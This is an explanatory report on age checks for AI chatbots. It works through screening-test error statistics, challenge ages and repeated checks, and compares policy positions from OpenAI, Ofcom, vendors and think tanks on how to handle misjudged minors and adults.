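# Error Rates at Scale in Age Checks for AI Chatbots

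## Age checks as screening tests

Companies that run AI chatbots increasingly try to work out whether a user is under 18. Users the company treats as minors get teen mode, a restricted version of the product, and everyone else gets the ordinary version. Few users provide proof of age, so the company usually has to guess, and it can make two kinds of error. It can give a minor the ordinary version (a missed minor) or put an adult in teen mode (a restricted adult). The largest services have hundreds of millions of accounts, so even a low error rate can affect millions of people.

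Age assurance is the general name for methods of finding out whether someone is above or below a certain age. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) separates two uses of it. Gambling and pornography sites use it to block minors, while general-purpose services, including AI chatbots, social media and search, use it to give minors safer default settings. An adult whom a chatbot wrongly takes for a minor therefore keeps the service but loses some of its functions. The company also sees the same user repeatedly, so it can revise its first judgement.

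### Kinds of age check

The simplest check is self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date or clicks to confirm being over 18, and nobody checks the answer. Age verification establishes age from a document or record. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category both official documents, such as passports, and confirmation from a bank or public authority that already knows the user. In facial age estimation, as described by POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, the user takes or uploads a picture of their face, software turns it into a numerical representation, and a model trained on faces of known ages converts that representation into an age or age range. Unlike facial recognition, this does not establish who the person is. Age inference guesses age from how someone uses an account. OpenAI,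 the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version age prediction.

These methods fail in different ways. Self-declaration works as long as the user is honest. Documents give an accurate age, but many people, especially minors, have none. Anyone with a camera can use a face scan, but the scan cannot reliably distinguish a person just above the age limit from one just below it. As Rescorla and colleagues point out, it therefore has to reject everyone who is not clearly older than the limit. Behavioural signals cannot determine a new user's age because there is no behaviour to analyse yet.

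These terms are not always used consistently. The international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1 groups verification, estimation and inference under age assurance, according to 5Rights Foundation's *ISO/IEC 27566-1* page. But Rescorla and colleagues note that people in the field often use "age inference" for a different procedure, in which a provider looks the user up in commercial or government records by name, email address or phone number. Below, "age inference" always means inferring age from how an account is used.

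### The two-by-two table

Doctors screen large populations with quick, cheap, imperfect tests, and the standard way of describing those tests' errors also works for age checks. Each account belongs to either a minor or an adult, and the check either flags it as a minor's or doesn't, so there are four possible results.

| | Account belongs to a minor | Account belongs to an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags the account | True positive | False positive (restricted adult) |
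| Check does not flag the account | False negative (missed minor) | True negative |

"Positive" carries no praise. A pregnancy test is positive when it detects a pregnancy, and an age check, in the usage followed here, is positive when it detects a minor. Four quantities describe how well it does so:

- Sensitivity is the share of minors whom the check correctly flags.
- Specificity is the share of adults whom the check correctly leaves unflagged.
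- Prevalence is the share of minors among the accounts that go through the check.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to minors.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to minors, a prevalence of 10%. The check has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 minors and misses 10. Its specificity is 95%, so it correctly clears 855 of the 900 adults and wrongly flags the other 45.

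| | Minors | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged accounts, 45 belong to adults. One flag in three is therefore wrong, although the check errs on only one adult in twenty. There is no contradiction: 5% of a large group can be half as many people as 90% of a small one. The general formula is

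positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

and with the numbers above it gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%.

This result depends heavily on prevalence. If only 20 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, the same check would flag 18 minors and 49 adults, and nearly three in four flags would be wrong. Eric Rescorla gives the extreme case in *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a post on his blog, Educated Guesswork. A COVID test with a 5% false positive rate, given to 100 people in 2010, would have produced about five positive results, all wrong because nobody had the disease. A company that does not know how many of its users are minors therefore cannot say how many of its flags are correct, even if it has carefully measured sensitivity and specificity.

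Sensitivity also depends on the ages of the minors tested, because 17-year-olds are much harder to tell from adults than 14-year-olds are. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested face-scanning algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found that one algorithm passed 17-year-olds about five times as often as 14-year-olds. A test group with too many younger children will make the check look better than it is, so they advise anyone testing a working system to match the mix of 14-, 15-, 16- and 17-year-olds who will actually use it.

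Real checks sometimes return no result, an outcome the table omits, for example because a photograph is too dark or an account is too new. Suppose the system in the example cannot score 200 of the 1,000 accounts, including 20 that belong to minors, and performs as before on the rest. It then flags 72 minors and 36 adults. If the company treats unscored accounts as belonging to adults, it misses 28 minors instead of 10. If it treats them as belonging to minors, it misses only 8 but restricts 216 adults. The quoted sensitivity is 90% in both cases, so a reader needs to know how the company treats unscored accounts as well as its error rates.

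### One threshold, two errors

A face scan returns an estimated age, and an inference system typically returns something like a probability that the user is under 18. Few checks produce a plain yes or no, so someone has to choose the cut-off that turns the result into a decision. Rescorla compares this to a home pregnancy test, which measures a hormone that everyone has to some degree. The manufacturer decides what level counts as a pregnancy. A lower cut-off detects more pregnancies but gives more false positives, and a higher one does the opposite. For a given measurement, no cut-off minimises both kinds of error.

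The table below applies this to the 1,000 accounts. The middle row shows the check already described, and the other figures are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| Setting | Missed minors | Restricted adults | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags on weak evidence | 3 | 135 | 97% | 85% | 42% | 86.2% |
| Middle setting | 10 | 45 | 90% | 95% | 67% | 94.5% |
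| Flags on strong evidence only | 40 | 9 | 60% | 99% | 87% | 95.1% |
| Flags nobody | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% | – | 90.0% |

Overall accuracy, in the last column, is the share of all accounts that the check classes correctly. It comes out highest for the setting that misses 40% of the minors. A check that flags nobody at all still reaches 90%, which beats the setting that misses only three minors in a hundred. The reason lies in the formula:

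accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

With one minor for every nine adults, specificity counts nine times as much as sensitivity in the accuracy figure, so a company can raise that figure by flagging fewer people. That may be the right choice, but readers can't detect it from the accuracy figure alone. Likewise, the 12% error reported for ChatGPT's age prediction can't be converted into a number of people without knowing whether it covers minors, adults or both. New York's rules for social media feeds avoid this problem by testing the errors separately. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* lists false positives, false negatives and inconclusive outcomes as separate items in each method's yearly certification.

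Vendors of face scans often quote another single figure, the mean absolute error. This is the average gap, in years, between estimated and true age:

mean absolute error = (1 ÷ N) × the sum over all N people of |estimated age − true age|

The vertical bars remove the sign, so an estimate two years too high counts the same as one two years too low. But the sign matters for a threshold check. If one program adds a year to everybody's age and another subtracts a year, both have a mean absolute error of exactly one year. With the pass mark at 18, the first admits every 17-year-old, while the second admits none but also turns away every 18-year-old. Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that the measure is not appropriate for threshold checks because it does not show how many estimates are large overestimates.

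Mean absolute error is an average, though it is easy to misread as a limit. Some estimates will be off by less than this and others by a good deal more. The *Facial Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) from Yoti, a British company that sells facial age scans, reports a mean absolute error of 1.3 years for children aged 6 to 12 but explains it as meaning that the software would place them within 1.3 years of their age.

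### Challenge ages

Small errors cause the most harm when a service sets its pass mark exactly at the legal age. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) makes this point about identity registers, where, without a margin, every slight misestimate near the boundary becomes a wrong decision. Shops and pubs faced the same problem long before software was used to check ages. Bar staff in England and Wales cannot be sure by eye who is 18, so many pubs ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 21, and most English supermarkets ask anyone who looks under 25.

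Age-checking software can use a challenge age, which is a pass mark set above the legal age. Under what Hanaoka and colleagues call a Challenge-T policy, the system accepts anyone whose estimated age is T or more and sends everyone else to another kind of check. T = 25 is common where the legal age is 18. Yoti suggests a buffer of three to five years for strictly regulated goods and services such as alcohol and gambling.

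Raising the challenge age lets fewer minors pass but fails more adults, because it moves the threshold without making the age estimate more accurate. Hanaoka and colleagues measured a weighted share of minors who pass, which gives most weight to those closest to 18, and the share of adults aged 18 to 71 who fail. For one Yoti algorithm, raising the challenge age from 22 to 31 cut the weighted share of minors who passed from 4.8% to 0.1% and raised the share of adults who failed from 5.3% to 21.6%. The adults who fail are mostly young, since even a 22-year-old whose age is estimated correctly fails a Challenge 25 check.

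Whether that failure counts as an error is open to argument. Hanaoka and colleagues attribute the inconvenience to the technology, since the policy exists only because the technology is imperfect. They reject the argument that people between 18 and the challenge age should expect to show proof, as they do in a supermarket, and that the statistics should discount their inconvenience. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, because an adult of 20 in teen mode is restricted whether the software misjudged their age or the company chose a cautious cut-off.

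A margin can also favour the applicant. In the identity-register study, the software compares its age estimate with the applicant's declared age. It refers the case to a human reviewer only if the estimate falls on the opposite side of the threshold from the declared age by more than the margin. One setting puts the margin at a tenth of the threshold, or 1.8 years at age 18, so an applicant who claims to be an adult would be reviewed only if the software estimated an age below about 16. Compared with a challenge age, such a margin burdens fewer honest applicants but lets more minors pass as adults.

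### Errors that recur and errors that do not

An error rate also doesn't show whether the same people are misjudged each time. Rescorla distinguishes random errors, which change from one test to the next, from deterministic ones, which tend to recur when the same person is tested again. Face scans produce both. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age-estimation algorithms on 1,688 frames from a one-minute video of Patrick Grother, a member of their team. The estimates changed from frame to frame even while he sat nearly still, too quickly for ageing to be the cause, and they changed more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They also tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

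The team then used 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself every day since 2000. The estimates again varied from day to day, but they were also consistently biased. The six algorithms first tested overestimated his age by around five years, often across the whole series. The team could not explain why. Some people look older or younger than they are, and software that misjudges a person's age for this reason will probably make the same error when it checks them again.

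Whether errors are random or recurring matters when people can retake the test. Suppose that a minor has a 10% chance of passing as an adult, as in the example above, and that the service allows five attempts. If the errors are purely random, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they are purely recurring, the chance stays at 10%, because the same minors pass every time. Averaging several images reduces random error but not recurring bias.

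For chatbots, the more important case is a check that the company repeats in the background. If the example check, which wrongly flags 5% of adults, ran once a month for a year and its errors were purely random, 46% of adults would be wrongly flagged at least once (1 − 0.95¹²), though the next run would probably clear each of them. If the errors were purely recurring, the figure would stay at 5%, but those adults would remain flagged all year unless they could provide a different kind of evidence, such as a document. Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases, and a published error rate does not show where.

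Companies usually supply that other evidence through a fallback sequence, which the industry calls a waterfall. A user who fails a face scan, for example, may then show an identity document. The second check helps less if it wrongly rejects the same people as the first. If each check rejects 30% of 18-year-olds, 9% fail both when the failures are independent, and 30% do when the same people fail each one. Rescorla thinks independence is more likely for face scans and documents, since there is little reason for people without identity papers to look unusually young. The sequence also gives minors more than one chance to pass, so two independent checks that each let through 10% of minors will together let through 19%.

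### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Many documents from regulators and vendors treat passing the check as the positive result. They use "false positive" for a minor who passes as an adult, whereas this report uses it for an adult flagged as a minor.

| What happens | Positive means "flagged as a minor" (usage here) | Positive means "passed as an adult" | Neutral term |
|---|---|---|---|
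| Minor treated as an adult | False negative | False positive | False accept |
| Adult treated as a minor | False positive | False negative | False reject |

NIST follows the "passed as an adult" convention. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives 0.017 as the lowest false positive rate for a Challenge 25 rule in May 2026, meaning the share of people under the age limit who passed. NIST's pages on single algorithms use the term more broadly, for anyone below the challenge age whom the software places at or above it. A 20-year-old who passes a Challenge 25 check can therefore count as a false positive despite being a legal adult.

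New York's attorney general released the state's final rules on July 28, 2026, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). The rules govern how social media platforms decide whether a user is an adult, and they use "false positive rate" as NIST does, to mean the share of minors wrongly classified as adults. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the limits: 0.1% for minors up to age 7, 1% at ages 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. These limits are looser at the ages where minors are hardest to tell from adults, and they don't cap the share of adults wrongly restricted.

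Yoti uses "positive" in two opposite senses in one document. Its summary gives a "true positive rate" of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds correctly estimated to be under 21, so a positive is a minor whom the software identifies as under 21. A few pages later, it defines a true positive as a person correctly estimated to be over 18. Biometric Update's *Yoti confirms compliance for MyFace liveness tool with iBeta PAD retests* also mixes the two senses in figures from the company, giving a false positive rate of 6 in 1,000 and a true positive rate of 99.4%, both for 13- to 17-year-olds. These rates add up to 100% because the first counts the minors who got through and the second counts those who did not. If "positive" had one meaning, the two rates would describe different groups and would have no reason to add up to 100%.

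Rescorla avoids this difficulty by writing "false accept" and "false reject". When a source uses other terms, the denominator shows which group a rate describes, because a rate out of all minors can only describe minors, whatever the source calls it.

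## Three views on how chatbots should handle age errors

No threshold can both catch every minor and avoid restricting any adults, so someone must decide which error to tolerate and who should have to correct it. OpenAI and several social media companies infer age from behaviour, put doubtful accounts in teen mode and leave it to wrongly restricted adults to object. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and the companies that sell age checks consider inference too weak and want active checks, in which users supply evidence such as a face scan or a document. Some think tanks, academics and privacy advocates argue that children's safety on chatbots should not depend on checking ages at all, or at least not on checking everyone's.

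These camps overlap. OpenAI relies on face scans to correct its own guesses about users' ages, the vendors' trade body does not want a check before every conversation, and a think tank that opposes compulsory checks speaks well of OpenAI's system. The camps disagree mainly about what a company should do with a user whose age it does not know.

### Infer age and let adults correct mistakes

OpenAI committed to inferring users' ages on September 16, 2025. The month before, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, had sued the company over ChatGPT's alleged part in his death. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, chief executive Sam Altman (2025) described the decision as a choice among three conflicting principles. He argued that people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor or a lawyer, so their conversations deserve similar privacy. He also held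 that adults should be free to use the product as they wish, within very broad limits, and that minors need significant protection from a new and powerful technology. For minors, he ranked safety above privacy and freedom.

In Altman's examples, ChatGPT should help an adult write a short story that depicts a suicide, but it should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing. It should flirt with an adult who asks, but not with a teenager. If a minor has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents and, if it cannot reach them and harm is imminent, the authorities. Because these rules require OpenAI to tell adults from minors, Altman's plan was to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT and to use the under-18 version when in doubt. He said OpenAI might also ask for identity documents in some cases or countries, which he called a privacy compromise for adults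 but "a worthy tradeoff". He said on X that he did not expect everyone to agree, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle, and said that parental controls would be the most reliable tool for families in the meantime. Its case for age prediction rests on how errors are handled. When prediction began to roll out on January 20, 2026, the company promised in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that adults placed in the wrong group would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access, by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. According to its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, users can keep using ChatGPT with teen protections without verifying, and OpenAI stops running age prediction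 on an account once its user has verified. An adult who has verified therefore cannot be flagged again by later background checks, however erratic the predictions are.

Two social media services make much the same argument. YouTube announced in July 2025 that it would estimate the age of some US users from their searches, the kinds of video they watch and the age of the account. It would use the estimate regardless of the birthday the user had given, and an adult it mistook for a minor could verify their age with a credit card or a government document. Ignoring the stated birthday is one advantage of inference over self-declaration, because users can't avoid the age check just by entering a false date. Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, said in February 2026 that over 90% of its users would never have to do anything, because its existing systems could work out their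 age group. It said its model does not read the content of messages. Discord concedes that it will put a small percentage of accounts in the wrong group, but says users can fix this in a few minutes without contacting support.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because it counts people who can keep using Discord as they already do without verifying, and most users never try to enter the age-restricted areas where the question comes up. The 90% may therefore include adults whom Discord has failed to recognise as adults and who haven't noticed. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, a co-founder, said only that the company's internal systems power the figure "in part", according to GamesRadar+'s *We've made mistakes, Discord delays age verification rollout*. Discord postponed the worldwide launch after complaints from users. It has since introduced a scheme that will not require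 most users to confirm their age group, according to an editor's note on Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*.

Discord and YouTube also start from opposite assumptions. Every Discord account begins with teen settings, and the company lifts them only when it is confident that the user is an adult. YouTube adds protections when its system identifies a teenager. If both companies had the same model and the same evidence, Discord would restrict more adults and YouTube would miss more minors, because an account with too little history to judge stays restricted on Discord and unrestricted on YouTube. OpenAI says that it defaults to the safer version when it lacks confidence or information, which sounds closer to Discord's approach, but none of the announcements cited here gives the probability at which a company considers a user's age uncertain. A rule to use teen mode when in doubt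 is incomplete until the company sets that threshold, since moving it changed each kind of error more than tenfold in the invented example of 1,000 accounts.

Supporters of age inference promise that errors can be undone, which is a good answer for adults wrongly placed in teen mode but a weaker one for minors the system misses. These adults have a reason to complain, and the company learns from the complaint that its estimate was wrong. A 15-year-old with the ordinary version has no such reason, so the error will go uncorrected unless a later prediction catches it.

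Some adults placed in the restricted version may be unable to correct the error by verifying their age. OpenAI notes on the help page that access to verification varies by account, and that some mobile users have seen a "Verify age" button that does not work. Adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the ordinary version can verify at any time, but others have to check their settings to see whether they have the option.

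Some people who accept age inference want outsiders to examine it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (October 27, 2025) calls for both OpenAI and external auditors to test the company's system rigorously, and for one set of rules across the United States. The centre objected that OpenAI had changed course too quickly. Barely a month after putting teen safety first, Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults from December. Whether or not that plan went ahead, it is relevant to the error rate a company can tolerate, because the more the adult version allows, the worse it is to give it to a child by mistake.

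### Require an active check

In *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, published on July 15, 2026, Ofcom objects that a service can infer a child's age only after the child has signed up and used it long enough to leave a trail of activity. Ofcom had already ruled out inference for pornography sites and other services that must keep children away, and it now says that inference cannot be appropriate for enforcing a minimum age either. Services that use inference to meet their other duties towards children should switch to a method that Ofcom recognises as highly effective, or prove to Ofcom, with reliable and compelling evidence, that inference works.

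The report deals with pornography, social media and dating services, so it applies to chatbots partly by analogy. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), an article from CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics, notes that Ofcom considers chatbots to fall under the UK's Online Safety Act but has conceded that it is still unsettled how to turn the Act's duties into workable rules for them. The timing argument is strongest where the child should never have been admitted. ChatGPT admits teenagers from the age of 13 and only changes what they get, so it could close the gap by starting every new account in teen mode. But if one new user in ten is a minor, as in the earlier example, nine out of ten of the accounts restricted this way would belong to adults.

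A second argument is that minors can fool inference. The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, makes this argument in *AI needs more than Age Inference to protect kids* (April 22, 2026). A system that looks for childish language and talk of school will catch the children who fit that pattern. A child who opens with questions about refinancing a mortgage will look like an adult, and the system will already be treating the child as one when the conversation turns to something harmful. On most services, users can get through even more easily by typing a false age or telling the chatbot that they are 18. The association also complains that AI companies do not publish their error rates. When somebody at a conference asked a leading provider how accurate its inference was, the provider answered "in line with industry standards" and declined to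 say what the standards were.

The trade body has a commercial interest in this argument, since its members sell the alternative. It also describes the mortgage trick without reporting any trial of it, so its article doesn't show how many children would think of the trick or how often it would work. OpenAI and YouTube use signals such as account age and patterns of use over time, which a single conversation about mortgages would not change much. The complaint about unpublished error rates is still valid, despite the trade body's commercial interest.

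The association says that putting every AI interaction behind a passport check would be disproportionate and commercially impractical. It wants companies to ask for evidence of age only when a conversation moves towards a high-risk subject, because a conversation can begin with homework and drift, whereas a web page can be classified in advance. The evidence could be a document or a face scan with a buffer age, the trade's name for the margin in a challenge age. It could also be what the association calls more reliable inference, from data attached to an email address or phone number, which is closer to looking someone up than to monitoring their use of the account. The check could run on the user's own device and send the chatbot company only confirmation that the user is over 18. Independent auditors would certify the providers against published standards, including ISO/IEC 27566-1.

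This design adds a second detector, and the errors of the two combine. Suppose the software spots 90% of the conversations that turn dangerous and the check stops 90% of the minors in them. Together they would stop only 81% of minors in dangerous conversations, because the company would never ask 10% for their age and another 9% would get past the check. The company also has to decide which subjects the software treats as high-risk, and people disagree about that.

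The strongest argument for active checks is that outsiders can measure and adjust them. NIST regularly tests face-scanning programs on thousands of photographs of people whose ages are known. Its results show regulators the effect of changing the challenge age. When that age rose from 22 to 31, the Yoti algorithm let through far fewer minors but failed about four times as many adults. A chatbot company can adjust its inference threshold in the same way, but outsiders cannot see the effect because testing such a system requires the account histories of users whose true ages are known. The difference is partly due to access, so an auditor with access to OpenAI's data could narrow it. Until then, supporters of inference will mostly lack the kind of published figures that supporters of active checks can cite.

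Others who favour stricter checks argue from the cases of particular children. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters. In September 2025 she asked a US Senate subcommittee for proper age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, according to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on media and technology, told the same hearing that AI companions, chatbots built to simulate a relationship, should not be available to children below a certain age. Under these proposals, a minor missed by an age check would be using a product that the law was meant to keep them off entirely.

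In *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, a commentary in Singapore's Straits Times on August 21, Koh (2026) points out that neither inference nor a check at sign-up would cover people who use chatbots without an account. Google's Gemini allows this, which leaves the company with no history to analyse and no age to verify. Koh also argues that the rule has to bind all companies, because if only some check ages, users will move to whichever chatbot restricts them least. Lim Sun Sun, a professor of communication at Singapore Management University, told her that compulsory checks would make AI companies take more responsibility for younger users. Compulsory checks need not be active, however. The Singapore app store rules that Koh holds up as a model allow documents, credit cards and face scans, but they also allow companies to analyse how people behave online.

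### Protect children without relying on age checks

Many critics of age checks object only to laws that require them. Alex Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for this position in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (August 10, 2026). She accepts that suicides and other harms create a clear need for effective rules. But she opposes checks for all users because identity documents reveal who people are and some adults don't have any. Checks for only certain subjects raise another problem, because reasonable people will disagree about which conversations they should cover. She asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation is sexual, and whether one about a war is violent. She argues that parents know how mature their child is and what the child wants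 the chatbot for, whereas legislators have to set one rule for everyone.

Ambrose does not object to companies choosing to estimate ages. She lists OpenAI's age prediction among the industry practices that others should build on, and she considers age-estimation software more respectful of privacy than document checks. As evidence that the technology works, she cites Yoti's figure of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds, which is the share of them the software placed under 21. This supports her only in part, because the threshold is three years above 18 and the figure leaves out the adults whose inconvenience worries her.

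In place of compulsory checks, she proposes a "child flag". A parent would turn it on once, when setting up a phone or computer, and the device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for this signal and block that content. Adults would not have to prove their age, and the chatbot company would collect no new data. ITIF (2026) describes the rest of the programme as safeguards aimed at documented harms, with controls that families can adjust and better teaching about AI.

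A flag of this kind also makes errors, because it is optional and misses every child whose parents do not set it. Apple already runs something similar with the birth date entered when a device is set up. Transformer points out that a child may talk a parent into entering a false date, or may use a cheap second phone. The flag would wrongly restrict almost no adults, but nobody has measured how many minors it would miss. Anyone who prefers it has to think that most of the children at risk have attentive parents, or that a check would not protect the others much better.

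Two other think tanks oppose mandates for related reasons. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that laws restricting teenagers' use of chatbots would require companies to collect more data, and more sensitive data, about the people the laws are meant to protect. The James Madison Institute would rather regulate how chatbots behave towards users than who may use them. A rule about behaviour that applies to every user, such as a ban on impersonating doctors, works without knowing anyone's age.

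The New York University researchers at CSMaP describe themselves as sceptical and worry mainly about where excluded children will go. When Louisiana and other US states required age checks for pornography, some users hid their location with a VPN, software that routes their connection through another place. Others moved to sites that ignored the law, where some minors may have seen more extreme material. Similar sites gained large numbers of British visitors in the month after the UK began enforcing its rules. With chatbots, the alternatives include companies abroad and freely downloadable models that run on a home computer, where safeguards may be weak. This evidence comes from pornography sites, which shut users out. A teenager in a chatbot's teen mode has less reason to leave, but the researchers think the same thing could happen if minors find the restricted version inferior. They do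 not expect age checks to disappear, and think the most likely outcome is a mixture of parental controls, limits built in by developers and some checking of users.

Other critics oppose all age checks, whether or not a law requires them. The clearest example is the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Joe Mullin, its senior policy analyst, told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy and that no system is even close to perfect. When Discord announced its teen settings, EFF objected that age checks were spreading to platforms and places where no law required them. ITIF praises voluntary schemes of this kind, so the two organisations oppose many of the same bills for different reasons. They also disagree about the role of parents. ITIF wants families to decide, with some allowance for older teenagers' need for autonomy. EFF argues that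 a 17-year-old doesn't need parental permission to borrow a library book or use Wikipedia, and shouldn't need it to ask an AI assistant the same question.

Supporters of age checks often reply that modern cryptography solves the privacy problem. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets someone prove that they are over 18 without revealing anything else. Alexis Hancock, EFF's director of engineering, would prefer this to handing over a document but does not think it is enough. In the example she gave Transformer, someone proves to a verifier that they are under 18 one week and over 18 the next. The verifier then knows their birthday to within a few days, and no rule stops it from adding that to a profile. Kolas (2026) adds in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that such proofs still begin with an identity check somewhere, and that hackers can attack the place where it happens.

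Kolas's best evidence comes from the correction process on which age inference depends. In September 2025, hackers breached an outside supplier that worked for Discord and exposed about 70,000 government identity documents. Adults had submitted the documents, as the system required, to appeal automated estimates that wrongly marked them as possible minors. Discord says that the age-check companies it uses now had no part in the breach, that face scans never leave the user's device and that its suppliers delete documents quickly. These changes reduce the risk, though users have to take the deletion on trust.

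Zhang Renwen, who teaches communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Koh that safety filters designed for young people should be the default for all users, because harmful conversations affect adults as well. In the two-by-two table, this amounts to treating every account as a minor's. Sensitivity is 100%, so no minor is missed, but specificity is zero, so every adult gets the filters. Whether a company needs to know users' ages then depends on how strict the filters are. The proposal is attractive if they are light, for instance if they stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, which few adults want it to do. It is much less attractive if they rule out the short story about a suicide that Altman wants adults to be able to write.

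The table below applies four of these proposals to four invented users. The "Active check" column assumes a face scan with a challenge age of 25, followed by a document check for anyone who fails it.

| User | Inference, teen mode when in doubt | Active check | Flag set by parents | Same filters for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-year-old with a new account and a false birth date | Teen mode if new accounts count as doubtful, otherwise the ordinary version at first | Very likely fails | Protection only if a parent has set the flag | Protection |
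| 17-year-old who uses the chatbot as an adult would | Probably a missed minor | Usually fails | Protection only if a parent has set the flag | Protection |
| 20-year-old student | May end up in teen mode | Usually fails the scan and needs a document | No effect | Filters |
| 45-year-old who will not show a face or document | No effect unless flagged, then teen mode indefinitely | Loses whatever the check guards | No effect | Filters |

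### Where the three views part

These positions depend on four factual questions, and a different answer to any of them could lead a reasonable person to switch positions.

Companies that use inference prefer to count the people they ask for proof, while their critics count the people they misjudge. Both counts can be correct and still leave very different impressions. A service with 500 million adult accounts could truthfully say that it leaves 98% of its adults alone and still put 10 million of them in teen mode. Missed minors are harder to count because few of them come forward, and estimating their number requires knowing what share of accounts belong to minors as well as the error rate. Those who oppose compulsory checks for everyone object that such checks burden every adult who has to take one, including those judged correctly, and that neither count includes this burden.

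People also disagree about whether published error rates hold in use. Vendors' figures come largely from tests on photographs of people who were not trying to cheat, but a teenager who wants the adult version may well try. Ofcom says that highly effective checks work "when implemented properly", which leaves open how often services do this, and it accepts that no single method or process rules out circumvention. For age inference, there is often no public error rate to dispute. OpenAI says that the rollout is teaching it which signals improve accuracy, but outsiders cannot judge this until the company publishes results. Error rates for live accounts, broken down by age, would help to settle the matter for both methods.

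OpenAI describes the burden on a wrongly restricted adult as a selfie and perhaps a few minutes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many users are bothered less by the extra click than by being misread by a chatbot and then having to hand over more personal details. Some adults also cannot prove their age with a document. Transformer cites a University of Maryland estimate that 2.6 million Americans have no government identity document and 34.5 million lack an up-to-date one, with young people and people of colour over-represented. A selfie check helps many of them, but face scans are least reliable for people just over 18.

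The harm from a false positive also depends on what the company does with a flagged account. Koh describes Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, as the strictest of the large companies because it analyses users' activity and disables accounts that it judges to belong to minors. An adult whom Anthropic misjudges loses the whole service until the company corrects the mistake, while an adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen mode can still use the chatbot for most things. Because the same false positive rate does more harm when accounts are disabled, people who want minors off chatbots altogether need more accurate checks than those who want them in a gentler version.

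Finally, all the arguments for accepting that some adults will be wrongly restricted assume that teen mode protects the minors the company correctly identifies. OpenAI relaunched teen mode as ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company says that the protections should reduce exposure to harmful content about topics such as self-harm, eating disorders and explicit sex, and that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the relaunch. In *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on October 7, it rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

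Some protections worked, such as ChatGPT's refusal to engage in explicit sexual role play, but others failed, and some got worse under the new teen mode. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parent received no alerts. The test measured ChatGPT's responses to prompts and did not follow any teenagers, so it cannot show how much harm teen mode prevents. It does show that some minors whom the age check correctly identifies still don't get the protection it was meant to trigger.

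Each camp can use this result. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the product is safe, which would require a stricter check and make each wrong flag more harmful. People who want to regulate what chatbots do can treat the result as a reason to improve the product before arguing about who is using it. A correct flag can also take something useful away from a minor. Ambrose cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice, in a country where more than 122 million people live with a shortage of mental-health professionals. A teenager who finds teen mode evasive on these subjects may look for a chatbot with fewer safeguards, and any harm there would not appear in the first company's figures.

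## How chatbots infer age and what is known of their error rates

### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI gave almost no technical detail when it announced age prediction in September 2025. It gave details when it began the rollout on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026, with the European Union to follow within weeks. OpenAI said a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, based on how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, updated in November 2026, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

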